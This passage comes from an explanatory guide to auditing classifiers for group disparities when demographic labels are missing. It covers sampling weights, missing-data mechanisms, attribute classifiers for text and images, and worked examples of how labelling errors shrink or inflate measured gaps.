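Comments that mention transgender people make up 0.62% of the identity-labelled training comments. Their share of all 1.8 million comments is at least 0.14%, since 2,499 are already known, and probably below 0.62% if the preselection worked. The labels alone can't narrow this range. A purely random subset of 10,000 might therefore contain as few as 14 such comments, three of them toxic.

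Wulczyn and colleagues kept their two samples separate, which shows how large the effect can be. Personal attacks made up 0.9% of 37,611 randomly chosen comments and 16.9% of 78,126 comments by users whom Wikipedia had blocked for personal attacks. The random sample contained only about 340 attacks, too few to train a good classifier, and the blocked users' comments added about 13,200. But someone who used the pooled samples to estimate the attack rate across Wikipedia would get 11.7%, thirteen times the rate in the random sample. The blocked users' comments may also over-represent the kinds of attack that moderators notice, since Wulczyn and colleagues estimate that fewer than a fifth of attacks lead to a warning or block within a week.

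### Repairing the sample with weights

The website with 100,000 comments can safely enrich its sample if it records how it chose each comment. Suppose an earlier model flags 5,000 comments as likely to mention Muslims. The website sends a random half of these to raters, along with 2,500 random comments from the other 95,000.

| | Flagged | Not flagged |
|---|---|---|
| All comments | 5,000 | 95,000 |
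| Sent to raters | 2,500 | 2,500 |
| Found to mention Muslims | 1,500 | 25 |
| Selection probability | 0.5 | 0.026 |
| Weight | 2 | 38 |

In the annotated subset, 1,525 of 5,000 comments mention Muslims, or 30.5%. To estimate the share in the full collection, the website weights each comment by one divided by its selection probability. Each flagged comment then stands for 2 comments and each unflagged one for 38. The estimate is 1,500 × 2 + 25 × 38 = 3,950 comments, or just under 4%.

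The same problem affects calibration. Suppose the attribute classifier gives a score of 0.5 to 200 of the annotated comments, and that 80 of the 100 flagged comments among them mention Muslims, as do 20 of the 100 unflagged ones. The score looks perfectly calibrated, since 100 of the 200 mention Muslims. With the weights, however, these comments stand for 4,000, of which 920 mention Muslims, so only 23% of the comments with a score of 0.5 in the full collection do. A classifier that had learned the exact probability for every text would avoid this problem, because the website chose comments only by their text, but real classifiers give the same score to many texts whose true probabilities differ.

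An unweighted subset also biases any later correction for the classifier's errors. If the classifier finds 95% of the flagged mentions but only 40% of the unflagged ones, which tend to be less explicit, its sensitivity in the annotated subset is 94% without weights and 82% with them. A correction based on the unweighted figure would therefore allow for the classifier missing 6% of the group, when it actually misses 18%.

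Because of the weights, 25 annotated comments account for nearly a quarter of the estimated group (950 of 3,950 comments), and each additional one that the raters happened to find would add 38 to the total. The estimate of the group's size is still more precise than one from a simple random sample of 5,000 comments, which would contain only about 200 mentions.

Weighting also requires every record to have had some chance of selection. *Annotator in the Loop* (2024) describes another set of labels for 11,973 Civil Comments. Its developers dropped comments containing "Trudeau" or "Canada" from the later batches to limit Canadian politics. Weighting cannot make those batches represent the excluded comments. It is safer to give unpromising records a low probability of selection than to exclude them. *Optimized Labeling Resource Allocation for Prediction-Assisted Inference via OPAL* (2026) does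 this by assigning each record a probability of being labelled. Its method stays within the budget on average, though a particular run may label slightly more or fewer records.

The public Civil Comments data include no selection probabilities. An analyst could estimate them by training a model to distinguish comments with identity labels from those without. These estimates would be less reliable than probabilities recorded during selection, and the method would fail for any type of comment that was never preselected.

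### Three kinds of missing label

Whether weights can work depends on why the labels are missing. Statisticians distinguish three cases, with rather confusing names.

Labels are *missing completely at random* if every record had the same chance of getting one. This is true if the website picks 5,000 comments by lottery. The labelled records then differ from the rest only by chance.

Labels are *missing at random* if the chance that a label is missing depends only on things the analyst can see for every record. The flagged and unflagged comments are an example, and weights correct for the difference between them. Hospital records would be another example if younger patients were less likely to have a recorded ethnicity, but the chance of having one did not depend on ethnicity among patients of the same age.

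Labels are *missing not at random* if the chance that a label is missing depends on the identity itself, or on something else the analyst can't see, even among records that otherwise look the same. For example, a gay customer in a hostile town may skip a question about sexual orientation that a straight neighbour answers. In *Using Noisy Self-Reports to Predict Twitter User Demographics*, Wood-Doughty, Xu and colleagues (2021) searched Twitter profiles for phrases such as "Black woman" or "Asian guy". Of the 112,000 users they found, 40.8% were Black and 51.2% White, compared with 9.5% and 80.8% in a survey that asked Twitter users directly. The survey was not a perfect sample either, but a gap this large suggests that White users are much less likely to mention their race in a profile. Wood-Doughty and colleagues warn that a classifier trained only on people who take a certain action may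 not work for people who don't.

Audits face a further problem when the chance that a record has a label depends on the outcome. In the earlier example, rejected loan applicants were less willing to report their gender, so the lender measured a gap of 12.5 points instead of 20. The lender knows whom it approved, so it can weight the replies of approved and rejected applicants separately. The 300 approved women who replied stand for 500, and the 100 rejected women who replied also stand for 500, which gives the correct approval rate of 50%. The same calculation gives 70% for men, so the measured gap becomes 20 points.

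This works only because rejected women and rejected men were equally willing to reply. Suppose rejected women were more reluctant, so that the lender again gets 160 replies from rejected applicants, but 80 are from women and 80 from men. The weighted approval rates are now 55.6% and 63.6%, a gap of 8 points. The overall reply rates are the same as before, so the lender couldn't detect the problem from them.

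The lender could follow up with a random sample of the people who didn't reply, perhaps offering a small payment, and see whether their answers differ from those of the people who did. Researchers who have complete labels can also hide some of them to test how well a method works when labels are missing. *What Must a Fairness Audit Report When Demographic Data Is Incomplete?* hides labels once at random and once at rates that differ between the majority group and everyone else.

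### Planning the annotated subset

A simple random sample needs no weights and is often enough for large groups. But for a group that makes up 2% of the records, a random sample of 1,000 could easily contain as few as 11 members or as many as 29. Stratified sampling removes this uncertainty by fixing the number from each group in advance. *ProxyGuard* (2026) tests such a design for a 2% group but notes that its comparison leaves out the cost of recruiting or screening. That cost can be most of the budget, because finding 200 members of a 2% group means screening about 10,000 records. If a website has no labels showing which comments mention Muslims, it can stratify only by something it already has, such as an earlier model's score, as in the enriched sample above.

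On a fixed budget, having more raters per record means labeling fewer records. Wulczyn and colleagues tested how well a few raters could predict the majority verdict of ten others. The AUC was 0.885 for one rater, 0.955 for three, 0.971 for five and 0.985 for ten. For the cost of ten judgments on 5,000 comments, the website could get three judgments on more than 16,000. Three may be the better choice for training data, where the classifier can average out some of the noise. The records used to check the classifier deserve more raters, since mistakes in their labels look like mistakes by the classifier.

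Raters also need a way to answer "unclear". Borkan and colleagues gave raters a "Hard to Say" option for toxicity but not for identity. A rater who couldn't tell whether a comment referred to Muslims had to tick the box or leave it empty, and an empty box looks the same as a confident "no". If many raters choose "unclear", the website may need to show them more of the thread or reword the question.

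Finally, the website should set aside a random part of the annotated records for validation and never train on it. A classifier usually does better on records it was trained on, so the website needs unseen records to estimate how it will perform on the rest. Later corrections depend on this estimate. A random sample of 1,000 comments from the full collection will include only about 40 that mention Muslims. To include more, the website can add flagged comments to the validation set, provided it records their selection probabilities.

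Wulczyn and colleagues chose their classifier's threshold using randomly sampled comments, even though most of their annotated comments came from blocked users. At a threshold of 0.425, the classifier missed 37% of the attacks but wrongly labelled about the same number of harmless comments as attacks, so its total count of attacks was about right. These errors may not balance within every group of comments, so the researchers also compared the classifier's counts with the raters' separately for different years, for logged-in and anonymous users, and for comments with and without the word "thank".

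## Training the classifier and scoring the remaining records

The website from the earlier examples now has 5,000 comments with raters' marks and 95,000 without. It trains an attribute classifier on part of the annotated subset and keeps the rest to calibrate and test the classifier.

### From raters' marks to scores

The classifier should usually get only the information the raters had. The raters judged each comment by its text, so the website gives the classifier only the text. If it also included the name of the news site, the classifier might learn that one site often covers Islam and give high scores even to that site's comments about football.

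Classifiers are often too confident, so the website next calibrates the scores. It compares the scores of annotated comments that it didn't use for training with the raters' marks. If only 60% of the comments scored around 0.8 mention Muslims, it changes those scores to 0.6. Each group needs its own correction, because the scores for "Christian" can be accurate while the scores for "transgender" are far too high. For a small group, the website may only have enough annotated comments to correct two or three broad ranges of scores.

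The website then tests the finished classifier on the random comments it set aside for validation, which it must not have used for training or calibration. If the results are good enough, it scores the other 95,000 comments. It should store the scores as well as any hard labels, since nobody can recover a score from a hard label.

The website should also choose a rule for uncertain comments before it measures any gap, so that no one can pick the rule that gives the most convenient result. It can count a comment scored 0.5 as half a member of the group, leave it out or send it to a rater. Leaving out uncertain comments mostly removes indirect mentions, which the filter may treat differently from explicit ones. Some language models decline to label names, so an analyst who uses one also needs a rule for refusals.

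Awasthi and colleagues used census data to test sending uncertain records to raters. They looked up the true labels of the records their classifier was least certain about and kept the predicted labels for the rest. This method needed far fewer true labels to estimate the gap accurately than choosing records at random did, though they have no proof that it always works.

### Labelling 200 million people in LAION-400M

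LAION-400M is a public collection of about 400 million captioned images from the web, which developers use to train image models. In *Person-Centric Annotations of LAION-400M*, Girrbach, Alaniz and colleagues (2025) labelled the people in these images by perceived gender and perceived race or ethnicity. The collection had no such labels and was too large to label by hand, so the researchers used models instead of human raters.

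An object detector first drew a box around each person. Boxes with a side shorter than 30 pixels were discarded, because automatic gender labels no longer agreed reliably with human labels below that size. This left 199,931,986 boxes.

For gender, the researchers sampled 3 million boxes, 1 million each that a small model had provisionally labelled male, female and unclear. Three vision-language models, which answer questions about images, then labelled each box "male", "female", "mixed" (people of both genders in the box) or "unclear". All three agreed on about 2.2 million boxes. The researchers took 25,000 boxes per category, nearly all from these, and used 80% of them to train a much smaller classifier. One of the three models hardly ever answered "mixed", so for that category they replaced it with another model and accepted some boxes on which only two models agreed. The classifier labelled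 97.2% of the test boxes correctly.

For race and ethnicity, the researchers used seven categories and searched the captions for matching country names and related terms. They sampled 1 million boxes per category from the matching images. A box qualified only if all three models chose the category that the caption suggested. This happened for 33.5% of the candidates for "Black" but only 2.7% of those for "Latino". Many of the rejected candidates were probably easy to classify but had misleading captions, since a caption that mentions Mexico may belong to a photograph of a tourist. The researchers again took 25,000 boxes per category, plus 25,000 that all three models labeled unclear. The resulting classifier's test accuracy was 87.4% (87.3% in the appendix).

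The two classifiers then labelled all 200 million boxes. About 42% showed men and 35% women. White people made up about 28%, roughly four times the share of Black people, the next largest group. More than half of the boxes got the label "unclear" for race.

### Why agreed cases flatter a classifier

The test boxes came from the same selection as the training boxes. The three models disagreed on more than a quarter of the boxes in the gender sample, and almost none of these were in the test set. If the classifier got 97% of the boxes the models agreed on right but only 80% of the others, its accuracy on the whole sample would be about 92%. The 80% is hypothetical, and the true figure is hard to find because many of the disagreements were about whether a box was "unclear".

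Other research shows that the difference can be large. *Is it a Fruit, an Apple or a Granny Smith?* (2019) describes a classifier that predicts which word in a hierarchy people would naturally use for an object. It was trained on 453 concepts on which two annotators agreed. On 65 concepts on which they disagreed, it was right 62% of the time, hardly better than chance. That sample is small, but *Agreeing to Disagree* (2021) also reports that offensive-language classifiers perform much worse as agreement among the test set's annotators falls.

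Training on cases where annotators agree is easier to defend than testing on them. In *Agreeing to Disagree*, training data with high or mild agreement worked best, even for the most disputed test examples. However, *A Petri Dish for Histopathology Image Analysis* (2021), which used medical images labelled by seven annotators, found that leaving out images with only four or five matching votes did not hurt performance, but training only on the unanimous images produced a worse classifier than training on all of them.

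The LAION test labels also came from models, so the 97.2% measures how well the classifier reproduces the answers the three models agreed on, including any shared mistakes. On two outside datasets with human gender labels, its accuracy was 95% and 90%. Girrbach and colleagues attribute the lower figure to errors in that dataset's labels, because several other models disagreed with 10% to 13% of them and some of the labels looked wrong on inspection. But models can make the same mistakes, so their agreement is weak evidence that the human labels were wrong.

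The race test set was also artificially balanced, with equal numbers of all eight categories, including "unclear". The classifier correctly labelled 91% of the Latino boxes in this set, and 92% of the boxes it labelled Latino were correct. These figures imply that it mislabelled about 1.1% of the other boxes as Latino. If 10,000 of a million ordinary boxes showed Latino people, a classifier with the same error rates would correctly label 9,100 of them and mislabel about 11,200 other boxes as Latino, so more than half of its "Latino" labels would be wrong.

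Girrbach and colleagues also had two people label 648 images, chosen to cover all the predicted genders and races. They measured agreement with Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement. For race and ethnicity, the classifier agreed with a person (average kappa 0.638) almost as well as the two people agreed with each other (0.654). For gender, the classifier never confused men with women, but it sometimes assigned a gender based on clothing when the people considered the image unclear.

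This is better evidence than the test accuracy because people supplied the labels. But the kinds of mistakes can differ even when the kappas are similar. If two people disagree in both directions, their differences partly cancel out in a total, whereas a classifier can make the same mistake millions of times. In the race test set, for example, the classifier mislabelled White people as "unclear" more often than it did people of other groups, so Girrbach and colleagues infer that the White share of the collection is probably even higher than they measured. Accepting only high-scoring race labels raised the White share but didn't change their other conclusions, so they kept all the labels.

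### Ready-made classifiers for LAION-5B

Training a classifier for one dataset takes a lot of work, but ready-made ones are available. In *Unmasking LAION-5B*, Dominguez-Catena, Paternain and Galar (2026) applied two, FairFace and DeepFace, to a sample from a larger collection in the same series. They tried to download about a million images, obtained 464,161, and found 79,902 faces large enough to analyse.

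The estimated male share was 57% to 61% with FairFace, depending on the part of the collection, and above 70% with DeepFace. The researchers calculated a sampling margin of at most 0.51 percentage points. That margin is correct for sampling error, but the difference between the two classifiers is around twenty times as large, and someone using only one of them would not have seen it.

Both classifiers found more men than women and a White majority or near-majority. Those findings are fairly reliable, although Dominguez-Catena and colleagues acknowledge that the two classifiers may share the same bias. Their results differed for smaller groups: DeepFace found fewer Black women than expected from the overall shares of women and of Black people, while FairFace found slightly more. No one checked the labels by hand, so it is unclear which classifier is more accurate.

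### Finding identity mentions in text

For text, the simplest attribute classifier is a list of words. In *TIDE*, Klu and Sethi (2023) compiled 15,123 English terms in three categories: race, nationality and ethnicity; religion; and gender and sexuality. They tested several ways of using the list on Civil Comments, treating the raters' identity labels as correct. The counts below combine all three categories.

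| Method | Labels wrongly added | Labels missed |
|---|---|---|
| Find a listed term anywhere, even inside other words | 40,746 | 1,616 |
| Match whole words against all forms of the terms | 7,240 | 956 |
| Match basic terms, but only if they seem to describe a person | 5,142 | 2,397 |
| Trained tagger | 5,799 | 1,386 |

The first method wrongly matches "Asian" inside "Caucasian". Matching whole words avoids this error but still counts "black" in "black coffee" as a race. The third method filters out many such cases but also discards real mentions. The trained tagger, a model that marks identity terms in context, had the best F1 score, which combines precision and sensitivity. Its lead over whole-word matching was small (91.9% against 91.1%), and it missed more mentions of religion.

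One reason may be the tagger's training data. Klu and Sethi noticed mistakes in the raters' labels, so they trained the tagger only on comments where the labels matched the word list's results. This would have excluded a comment about "same-sex marriage" that the raters labelled but the list missed. Klu and Sethi say their list doesn't cover this phrase, associated words such as "temple", or stereotypes such as "kinky hair".

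When human annotators saw the list's suggestions, their agreement with each other rose from 0.40 to 0.76 on a scale similar to kappa, and the typical time per judgment fell from 82.5 to 45.5 seconds. The suggestions are useful for producing training labels, but some of the extra agreement may come from annotators accepting the same suggestion. The raters who label the test set should not see the classifier's answers.

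A model trained directly on human labels can learn to recognize indirect mentions if it sees enough examples. In *Targeted Identity Group Prediction in Hate Speech Corpora*, Sachdeva, Barreto and colleagues (2022) trained one on 39,565 social media comments to predict which groups each comment was directed at or about. Their best model was trained on the share of annotators who chose each group, with more weight given to comments that had more annotators. Its F1 scores were between 0.7 and 0.85 for gender, race, sexual orientation and religion. At a threshold of 0.5, it missed mentions more often than it predicted ones that weren't there.

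The classifier did worst on groups with few examples, such as age and disability. Its AUC hides this problem. It was above 0.9 for every group, because most comments have nothing to do with a group like age and are easy to rank low. Its precision for age, averaged over different thresholds, was below 0.3. The groups with the fewest human labels most need imputation, but they are also the hardest for a trained model. For a small group with distinctive names, a word list may work better.

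Identity detectors can also help choose which comments people rate. To study how raters' own identities affect toxicity ratings, Goyal and colleagues used the identity labels in Civil Comments, along with models that detect mentions of the same identities, to select 8,500 comments related to African Americans, 8,500 related to LGBTQ people and 8,500 for comparison. They excluded comments with the relevant identity labels from the comparison group, but most of the dataset has no identity labels, so some of the remaining comments may have mentioned the groups anyway. The study didn't depend much on perfect detection because its results were the ratings people gave, whereas in an audit each detection mistake puts a comment in the wrong group.

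### Why accuracy is a poor guide

In the census experiment described earlier, Awasthi and colleagues found that the least accurate of seven gender classifiers gave the best estimate of the gap. They use a simplified model to explain how this can happen. It assumes that, among people with the same true group and the same true outcome, those the attribute classifier mislabels are as likely to get a positive decision from the audited model as those it labels correctly.

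If a lender's model approves 80 of 100 creditworthy men and 60 of 100 creditworthy women, the true gap is 20 points. Two gender classifiers could each mislabel 40 of these 200 people and produce different measured gaps. The first mislabels 20 men and 20 women. The group it labels as men contains 80 men and 20 women and has an approval rate of 76%, while the group it labels as women has a rate of 64%, so the measured gap is 12 points. The second mislabels 40 women and no men. The group it labels as men contains 100 men and 40 women and has a rate of 74.3%, while the group it labels as women contains only women and has a rate of 60%, so the measured gap is 14.3 points.

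In general, under this assumption,

measured gap = true gap × (p₁ + p₂ − 1)

where p₁ and p₂ are the shares of correct labels among the creditworthy people labelled as men and as women. This is a simpler way to write the formula that Awasthi and colleagues derive. The factor is 0.8 + 0.8 − 1 = 0.6 for the first classifier and 0.714 + 1 − 1 = 0.714 for the second. They prove that when the two groups are the same size, as here, the best classifier for a given number of mistakes makes them as unevenly as possible. Their plots show the same pattern for groups of different sizes. An uneven classifier is a bad way to count people, however, since the second one reports 140 men and 60 women.

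The analyst can also use the formula to correct the measured gap. If the factor can be estimated from a few labelled records, dividing the measured gap by it should give the true gap. Awasthi and colleagues tested this on 2,883 English and German footballers. The audited model predicted from a player's age and skill rating whether he earned more than the median wage, and the attribute classifier guessed his nationality from his name. The true gap averaged 14 points. Uncorrected estimates were off by 8.3 points on average, and a correction based on 250 labelled players reduced this error to 4.6. With only 100 labelled players, the corrected estimates were off by 5.4 points, compared with 8.4 for measuring the gap on those 100 players alone.

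The assumption is plausible for the footballers, because once a player's nationality and wage are known, his name should add no information about his age or skill. It fails for the census data, where both models use nearly the same information about each person, and the uncorrected estimate was more accurate than the corrected one. The results from the seven classifiers also show that the assumption fails. If it held, a measured gap could be too large only by chance, but six of the seven estimates were too large.

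### Shared inputs and shared training data

If both models use the same information, even the most accurate attribute classifier possible can invent a gap. Awasthi and colleagues prove this with a small example, which can be retold as a lender that approves homeowners and rejects renters:

| | Men | Women |
|---|---|---|
| Creditworthy homeowners | 100 | 100 |
| Creditworthy renters | 100 | 100 |
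| Other homeowners | 100 | 0 |
| Other renters | 0 | 100 |

Suppose a lender approves every creditworthy applicant who owns a home and rejects every one who rents. Half of the creditworthy men and half of the creditworthy women own homes, so there is no gap in the true positive rate. An analyst then trains a gender classifier that uses only home ownership. Among all applicants, two thirds of the homeowners are men and two thirds of the renters are women, so the most accurate rule is to label homeowners as men and renters as women. With these labels, the true positive rate is 100% for men and 0% for women, a measured gap of 100 percentage points. Assigning each applicant's gender by coin toss would be less accurate, but would correctly show no gap on average.

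Conversely, *Geometry of Relaxed Fair Regression* (2026) proves that a model can treat groups equally when each person is assigned to their most probable group, yet treat the true groups unequally. Suppose four neighbourhoods of 100 people each have 90, 60, 40 and 10 minority members. Hard labels count everyone in the first two neighbourhoods as minority members and everyone in the other two as non-members. If a lender approves only the people in the first and third neighbourhoods, it approves half of each labelled group. But it approves 130 of the 200 true minority members and only 70 of the 200 others, a gap of 30 percentage points.

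BISG has this weakness because it relies on addresses, which are also related to income and to insurers' prices. Xin and colleagues call for audit methods that allow for errors linked to geography and economic circumstances. Removing the shared inputs is sometimes possible, as with the footballers' names, but it usually reduces accuracy.

Shared training data can cause the same problem even if the inputs look different. Suppose the website builds both its abuse filter and its attribute classifier on the same language model, whose training data doesn't include a new coded insult for Muslims. The filter misses abuse that uses the insult, and the attribute classifier doesn't label that abuse as about Muslims. The missed abuse is then counted in the comparison group, so the filter appears to catch more of the abuse aimed at Muslims than it does.

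Girrbach and colleagues compared how often women appear with a word such as "sailor" in the LAION-400M image collection and in pictures from Stable Diffusion, an image generator trained on similar data. The gender balance in the collection explained about 64% of the variation in the generator's gender balance. But one of the three models used to label gender in the collection also labelled the generated pictures. If that model tends to mislabel female sailors as men, it lowers the measured share of women in both sets and makes the relationship look stronger than it is. This can't explain the whole result, because they found a similar relationship for CLIP, a model that matches images with text, using sets of pictures from other sources.

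The other problem is that the race classifier may have learned to treat soldiers or rubble as signs that someone is Middle Eastern. Its training images were selected by country names in their captions, and many captions that mention Iraq or Syria probably come from news reports about war. People labelled Middle Eastern appeared three times as often as expected in images whose captions contained crime-related words, and some of that association could come from the labelling. Girrbach and colleagues make a similar point about regional themes such as religions and sports, which they partly expected because they had used regions to find the training images.

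### Checking the scores before using them

Overall accuracy can be high despite all of these problems, so the website needs more specific checks. It can start by checking calibration for each group. On the random test comments, a group's scores should add up to roughly the number of comments the raters assigned to it. The website should also compare scores with the raters' marks within separate score ranges, because scores that are too high for explicit mentions and too low for indirect ones can still give the right total.

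Calibration by outcome is just as important. Suppose the classifier gives 100 harmless test comments a score of 0.5, and raters find that 50 of them mention Muslims. The score looks perfect until the website separates the comments that its filter removed from those it kept:

| | Removed | Kept | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mention Muslims | 28 | 22 | 50 |
| Do not mention Muslims | 12 | 38 | 50 |
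| Total | 40 | 60 | 100 |

The filter wrongly removed 56% of the comments that mention Muslims and 24% of the others, a gap of 32 points. But if the website gives every comment a score of 0.5, counting it as half in each group, both rates become 40% and the gap disappears. Calibrating the scores separately for removed and kept comments would fix this by changing the score to 0.7 for removed comments and about 0.37 for kept ones. To do this, raters must label enough comments of both kinds.

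Finally, the website should test the classifier on data that differ from its training data. Sachdeva and colleagues tested theirs on two outside collections. The F1 scores were all above 0.92 on HateCheck, which consists of constructed sentences that usually name their target plainly. On real posts from the social network Gab, they ranged from 0.24 for disability to 0.78 for sexual orientation. Accuracy for disability was still 97.2%, but guessing would have achieved 96.9%, because few of the posts concerned disability. Part of the drop may be due to different definitions, since the Gab annotators named a target only if a post was hateful.

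Testing on HateCheck alone would have made the model look nearly perfect, so the outside data should resemble the records the website wants to score. If the website's annotated comments are a year older than the rest, it should have raters annotate some recent ones, chosen and weighted like the enriched sample described earlier.

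## How labelling errors change a measured gap

When an attribute classifier mislabels a record, it moves that record into the wrong group along with its outcome. A group's measured rate is therefore an average over everyone the classifier put there:

measured rate = share of members × rate among those members + share of outsiders × rate among those outsiders

The group that a classifier labels as members is a mixture of members and non-members, and the share of members in it is the classifier's precision. The comparison group is also a mixture, because it contains the members that the classifier missed. This is arithmetic, so it holds for any classifier.

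The mixture leads to a simple formula if the mislabelled records are typical of their true groups. Suppose the true rates are μ₁ in the group and μ₀ outside it. If members make up a share p₁ of the imputed group, and true outsiders make up a share p₀ of the comparison group, then

measured rate in the group = p₁μ₁ + (1 − p₁)μ₀

measured rate outside it = (1 − p₀)μ₁ + p₀μ₀

measured gap = (p₁ + p₀ − 1) × (μ₁ − μ₀)

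The last line is the first minus the second. Awasthi and colleagues derived this formula for creditworthy men and women. Unless the classifier does worse than chance, the factor in brackets lies between 0 and 1, so the errors shrink the gap but can't reverse it or create one.

With more than two groups, labelling errors can make a measured gap wider than the true one. Xin and colleagues show that the average for each label is a weighted average over all the true groups, weighted by how many people from each group received that label. A third group with an extreme rate can therefore widen the measured gap between two others if the classifier often assigns its members to one of them.

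### Two gaps from the same error rates

Suppose a website has 100,000 harmless comments, of which 5,000 mention Muslims. Its filter wrongly removes 1,000 of these 5,000 (20%) and 7,600 of the other 95,000 (8%), so the true gap is 12 percentage points.

The attribute classifier has a sensitivity of 90% and a specificity of 95%. It finds 4,500 of the comments that mention Muslims and misses 500. It also wrongly puts 5% of the other comments, or 4,750, in the group. The imputed group therefore has 9,250 comments, and its precision is only 4,500 / 9,250, or 48.6%, although almost 95% of all the labels are correct.

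In Case A, the classifier's errors are unrelated to what the filter did. Of the 9,250 comments labelled as in the group, the filter removed 20% of the 4,500 that belong there (900) and 8% of the 4,750 that don't (380), so the measured rate is 1,280 / 9,250, or 13.8%. In the comparison group, the filter removed 100 of the 500 comments the classifier missed and 7,220 of the 90,250 others, so the measured rate is 7,320 / 90,750, or 8.1%. The measured gap is 5.8 points, less than half the true gap of 12 points. The formula also gives (0.486 + 0.994 − 1) × 12 = 5.8 points.

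An ordinary 95% confidence interval for this gap runs from about 5.0 to 6.5 points, far below the true 12.

In Case B, the filter and the attribute classifier react to some of the same words. A comment about a bombing by separatists might contain words that lead the filter to remove it and the classifier to label it as mentioning Muslims. Among comments outside the group, the classifier wrongly includes 15% of the 7,600 that the filter removed (1,140) and 4.13% of the 87,400 that it kept (3,610). The total is still 4,750 mistakes, so the specificity is still 95%. The sensitivity is still 90%, and the missed comments are still typical of the group.

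| Harmless comments | Number | Removed, Case A | Removed, Case B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mention Muslims, correctly labelled | 4,500 | 900 | 900 |
| Others, wrongly put in the group | 4,750 | 380 | 1,140 |
| Imputed group | 9,250 | 1,280 (13.84%) | 2,040 (22.05%) |
| Mention Muslims, missed | 500 | 100 | 100 |
| Others, correctly labelled | 90,250 | 7,220 | 6,460 |
| Comparison group | 90,750 | 7,320 (8.07%) | 6,560 (7.23%) |
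| Measured gap | | 5.8 points | 14.8 points |

The measured gap is now larger than the true gap of 12 points. The filter removed 24% of the comments wrongly put in the group (1,140 of 4,750), compared with 20% of the comments that actually mention Muslims. The labelling errors also take these removed comments out of the comparison group, which lowers that group's removal rate.

The errors in Case B are outcome-related, meaning their rate depends on what the audited model did with the record. Such errors can also produce a measured gap where none exists. If the filter removed 8% of each group's comments, the measured gap with the errors in Case B would still be 9 points.

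The same sensitivity and specificity could produce much more extreme results. If the filter had removed all 4,750 of the wrongly added comments and kept all 500 of the missed ones, the measured gap would be 59 points. If it had kept all 4,750 and removed all 500, the gap would be −3.5 points, and the filter would seem to favour comments that mention Muslims. Every accuracy figure for the attribute classifier would be the same either way. Awasthi and colleagues' general formula, which does not assume that mislabelled records are typical, therefore also needs the error rates among the records with a positive decision. In Case B, one of these is the 15%, which the website can learn only by annotating some of the comments that the filter removed.

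### The belief that errors only shrink gaps

Labelling errors make the gap look smaller in a simple comparison between two groups if the errors are unrelated to the outcome, as in Case A, but this does not hold in general. Many researchers expect it to, so they treat any gap they find as a cautious estimate. TeBlunthuis, Hase and Chan (2023), in *Misclassification in Automated Content Analysis Causes Bias in Regression*, call this a widespread misconception. They reviewed 48 studies that used text classifiers and found that 85% reported measures such as precision or sensitivity, but only one study corrected its results for the classifier's errors.

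An invented example in Chen and colleagues shows how location alone can inflate a gap. A lender serves an advantaged and a disadvantaged racial group, which live in different proportions in two neighbourhoods:

| Loans approved | Advantaged group | Disadvantaged group |
|---|---|---|
| High-income neighbourhood | 49 of 70 | 24 of 30 |
| Low-income neighbourhood | 6 of 30 | 21 of 70 |
| Total | 55 of 100 | 45 of 100 |

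The true gap in approval rates is 10 percentage points. An analyst who doesn't know anyone's race gives all residents of a neighbourhood the label of its larger group. The measured approval rates are then 73% and 27%, a gap of 46 points. Within each neighbourhood, the lender approves the disadvantaged group more often, so the measured gap mostly reflects the difference between the neighbourhoods.

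Labels from real classifiers can understate one gap and overstate another among the same people. Pipal, Wack and Vogel (2026), in *Who Gets Counted?*, inferred the race of 19,998 North Carolina voters with several tools and compared the results with the voters' own answers. In their sample, 20.4% of White voters and 73.3% of Black voters were registered Democrats, a gap of 52.9 points. Hard labels from every tool understated this gap, by between 36% and 65%. White voters were also 4.3 years older than Black voters on average. The traditional tools' hard labels understated this difference, while those from all three language models overstated it.

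One of those models, Claude Haiku 4.5, had the highest accuracy on the voters it labelled, at 89.3%. Its hard labels gave the most accurate estimate of the party gap but the least accurate estimate of the age gap, which they overstated by 6.0 years. Much of this error arose because Haiku labelled only half of the voters and often returned "Unknown" for older Black voters, so the Black voters it did label were unusually young. Pipal and colleagues separated this selection effect from the effect of wrong labels by using the labelled voters' true race to calculate the age gap among them. That gap was 4.4 years too large, so wrong labels added the other 1.6 years.

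Filling in Haiku's missing labels with a traditional tool's labels almost eliminated the error in the age gap, but increased the error in the party gap from 19.1 to 26.2 points. An analyst who checked only the age gap would have thought the combined labels were excellent.

### Car insurance premiums in North Carolina

Xin and colleagues also used their North Carolina data to measure how much of the distortion comes from mixing alone. The 1.85 million voters were all licensed drivers in the 100 ZIP codes with the most voters. Each voter's car insurance premium was the average monthly price for their ZIP code, age group and gender, assuming everyone had the same car, a clean driving record and good credit. Gaps between racial groups could therefore come only from differences in ZIP code, age and gender.

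The researchers used hard labels from BIFSG and calculated each group's average premium relative to that of White voters:

| Dollars a month above White voters | Reported race | Mixing alone | Inferred race |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black | 2.655 | 1.712 | 3.421 |
| Hispanic | 3.546 | 2.524 | 3.323 |
| Asian | 2.041 | 1.677 | 1.765 |
| Other | 2.533 | 1.330 | 2.928 |

The middle column compares the inferred groups after each person's premium is replaced with the average for their reported race. This gives every mislabelled person a premium typical of their true group, as in Case A.

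The figure of 1.712 for Black voters follows from the counts of correct and incorrect labels and the groups' average premiums. Of the people labelled Black, 73.9% are Black, 21.6% are White and the rest belong to other groups. Weighting the groups' average premiums by these shares gives the inferred Black group an average 2.084 dollars above that of true White voters. But 10.7% of the people labelled White are Black, and some belong to other groups, so the inferred White group's average is also above that of true White voters, by 0.372 dollars. The difference between 2.084 and 0.372 is 1.712.

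Mixing alone would have reduced the measured gap by more than a third, to 1.712. The gap measured with inferred race is 3.421, which is larger than the true gap and twice as large as mixing predicts. The difference comes from labelling errors related to the premium, as in Case B.

Xin and colleagues trace these errors to ZIP codes. BIFSG uses a person's address, so it tends to assign people to whichever group is common in their area. Every 100 Black residents a ZIP code has beyond the number predicted by the overall proportions add about 22 to BIFSG's overcount of Black residents. (The paper defines this error as the reported count minus the inferred one, but its regression results match the totals only with the opposite sign.) BIFSG therefore often labels White people in heavily Black areas as Black and Black people in heavily White areas as White. Black residents also had higher premiums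 in ZIP codes with more Black residents. The inferred Black group thus gains White people from areas with high premiums and loses Black people from areas with lower premiums, which widens the measured gap.

Xin and colleagues still found an association between labelling errors and premiums after accounting for the ZIP codes' racial make-up and local income, poverty and unemployment. The association was weaker for Black voters than for White voters, and this part of the evidence is less certain because it covers only 100 ZIP codes.

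Regulators usually want to know whether a gap remains after adjusting for legitimate pricing factors, so the researchers also calculated adjusted gaps:

| Dollars a month above White voters | Adjusted for age and gender: reported race | Inferred race | Also adjusted for local income, poverty and unemployment: reported race | Inferred race |
|---|---|---|---|---|
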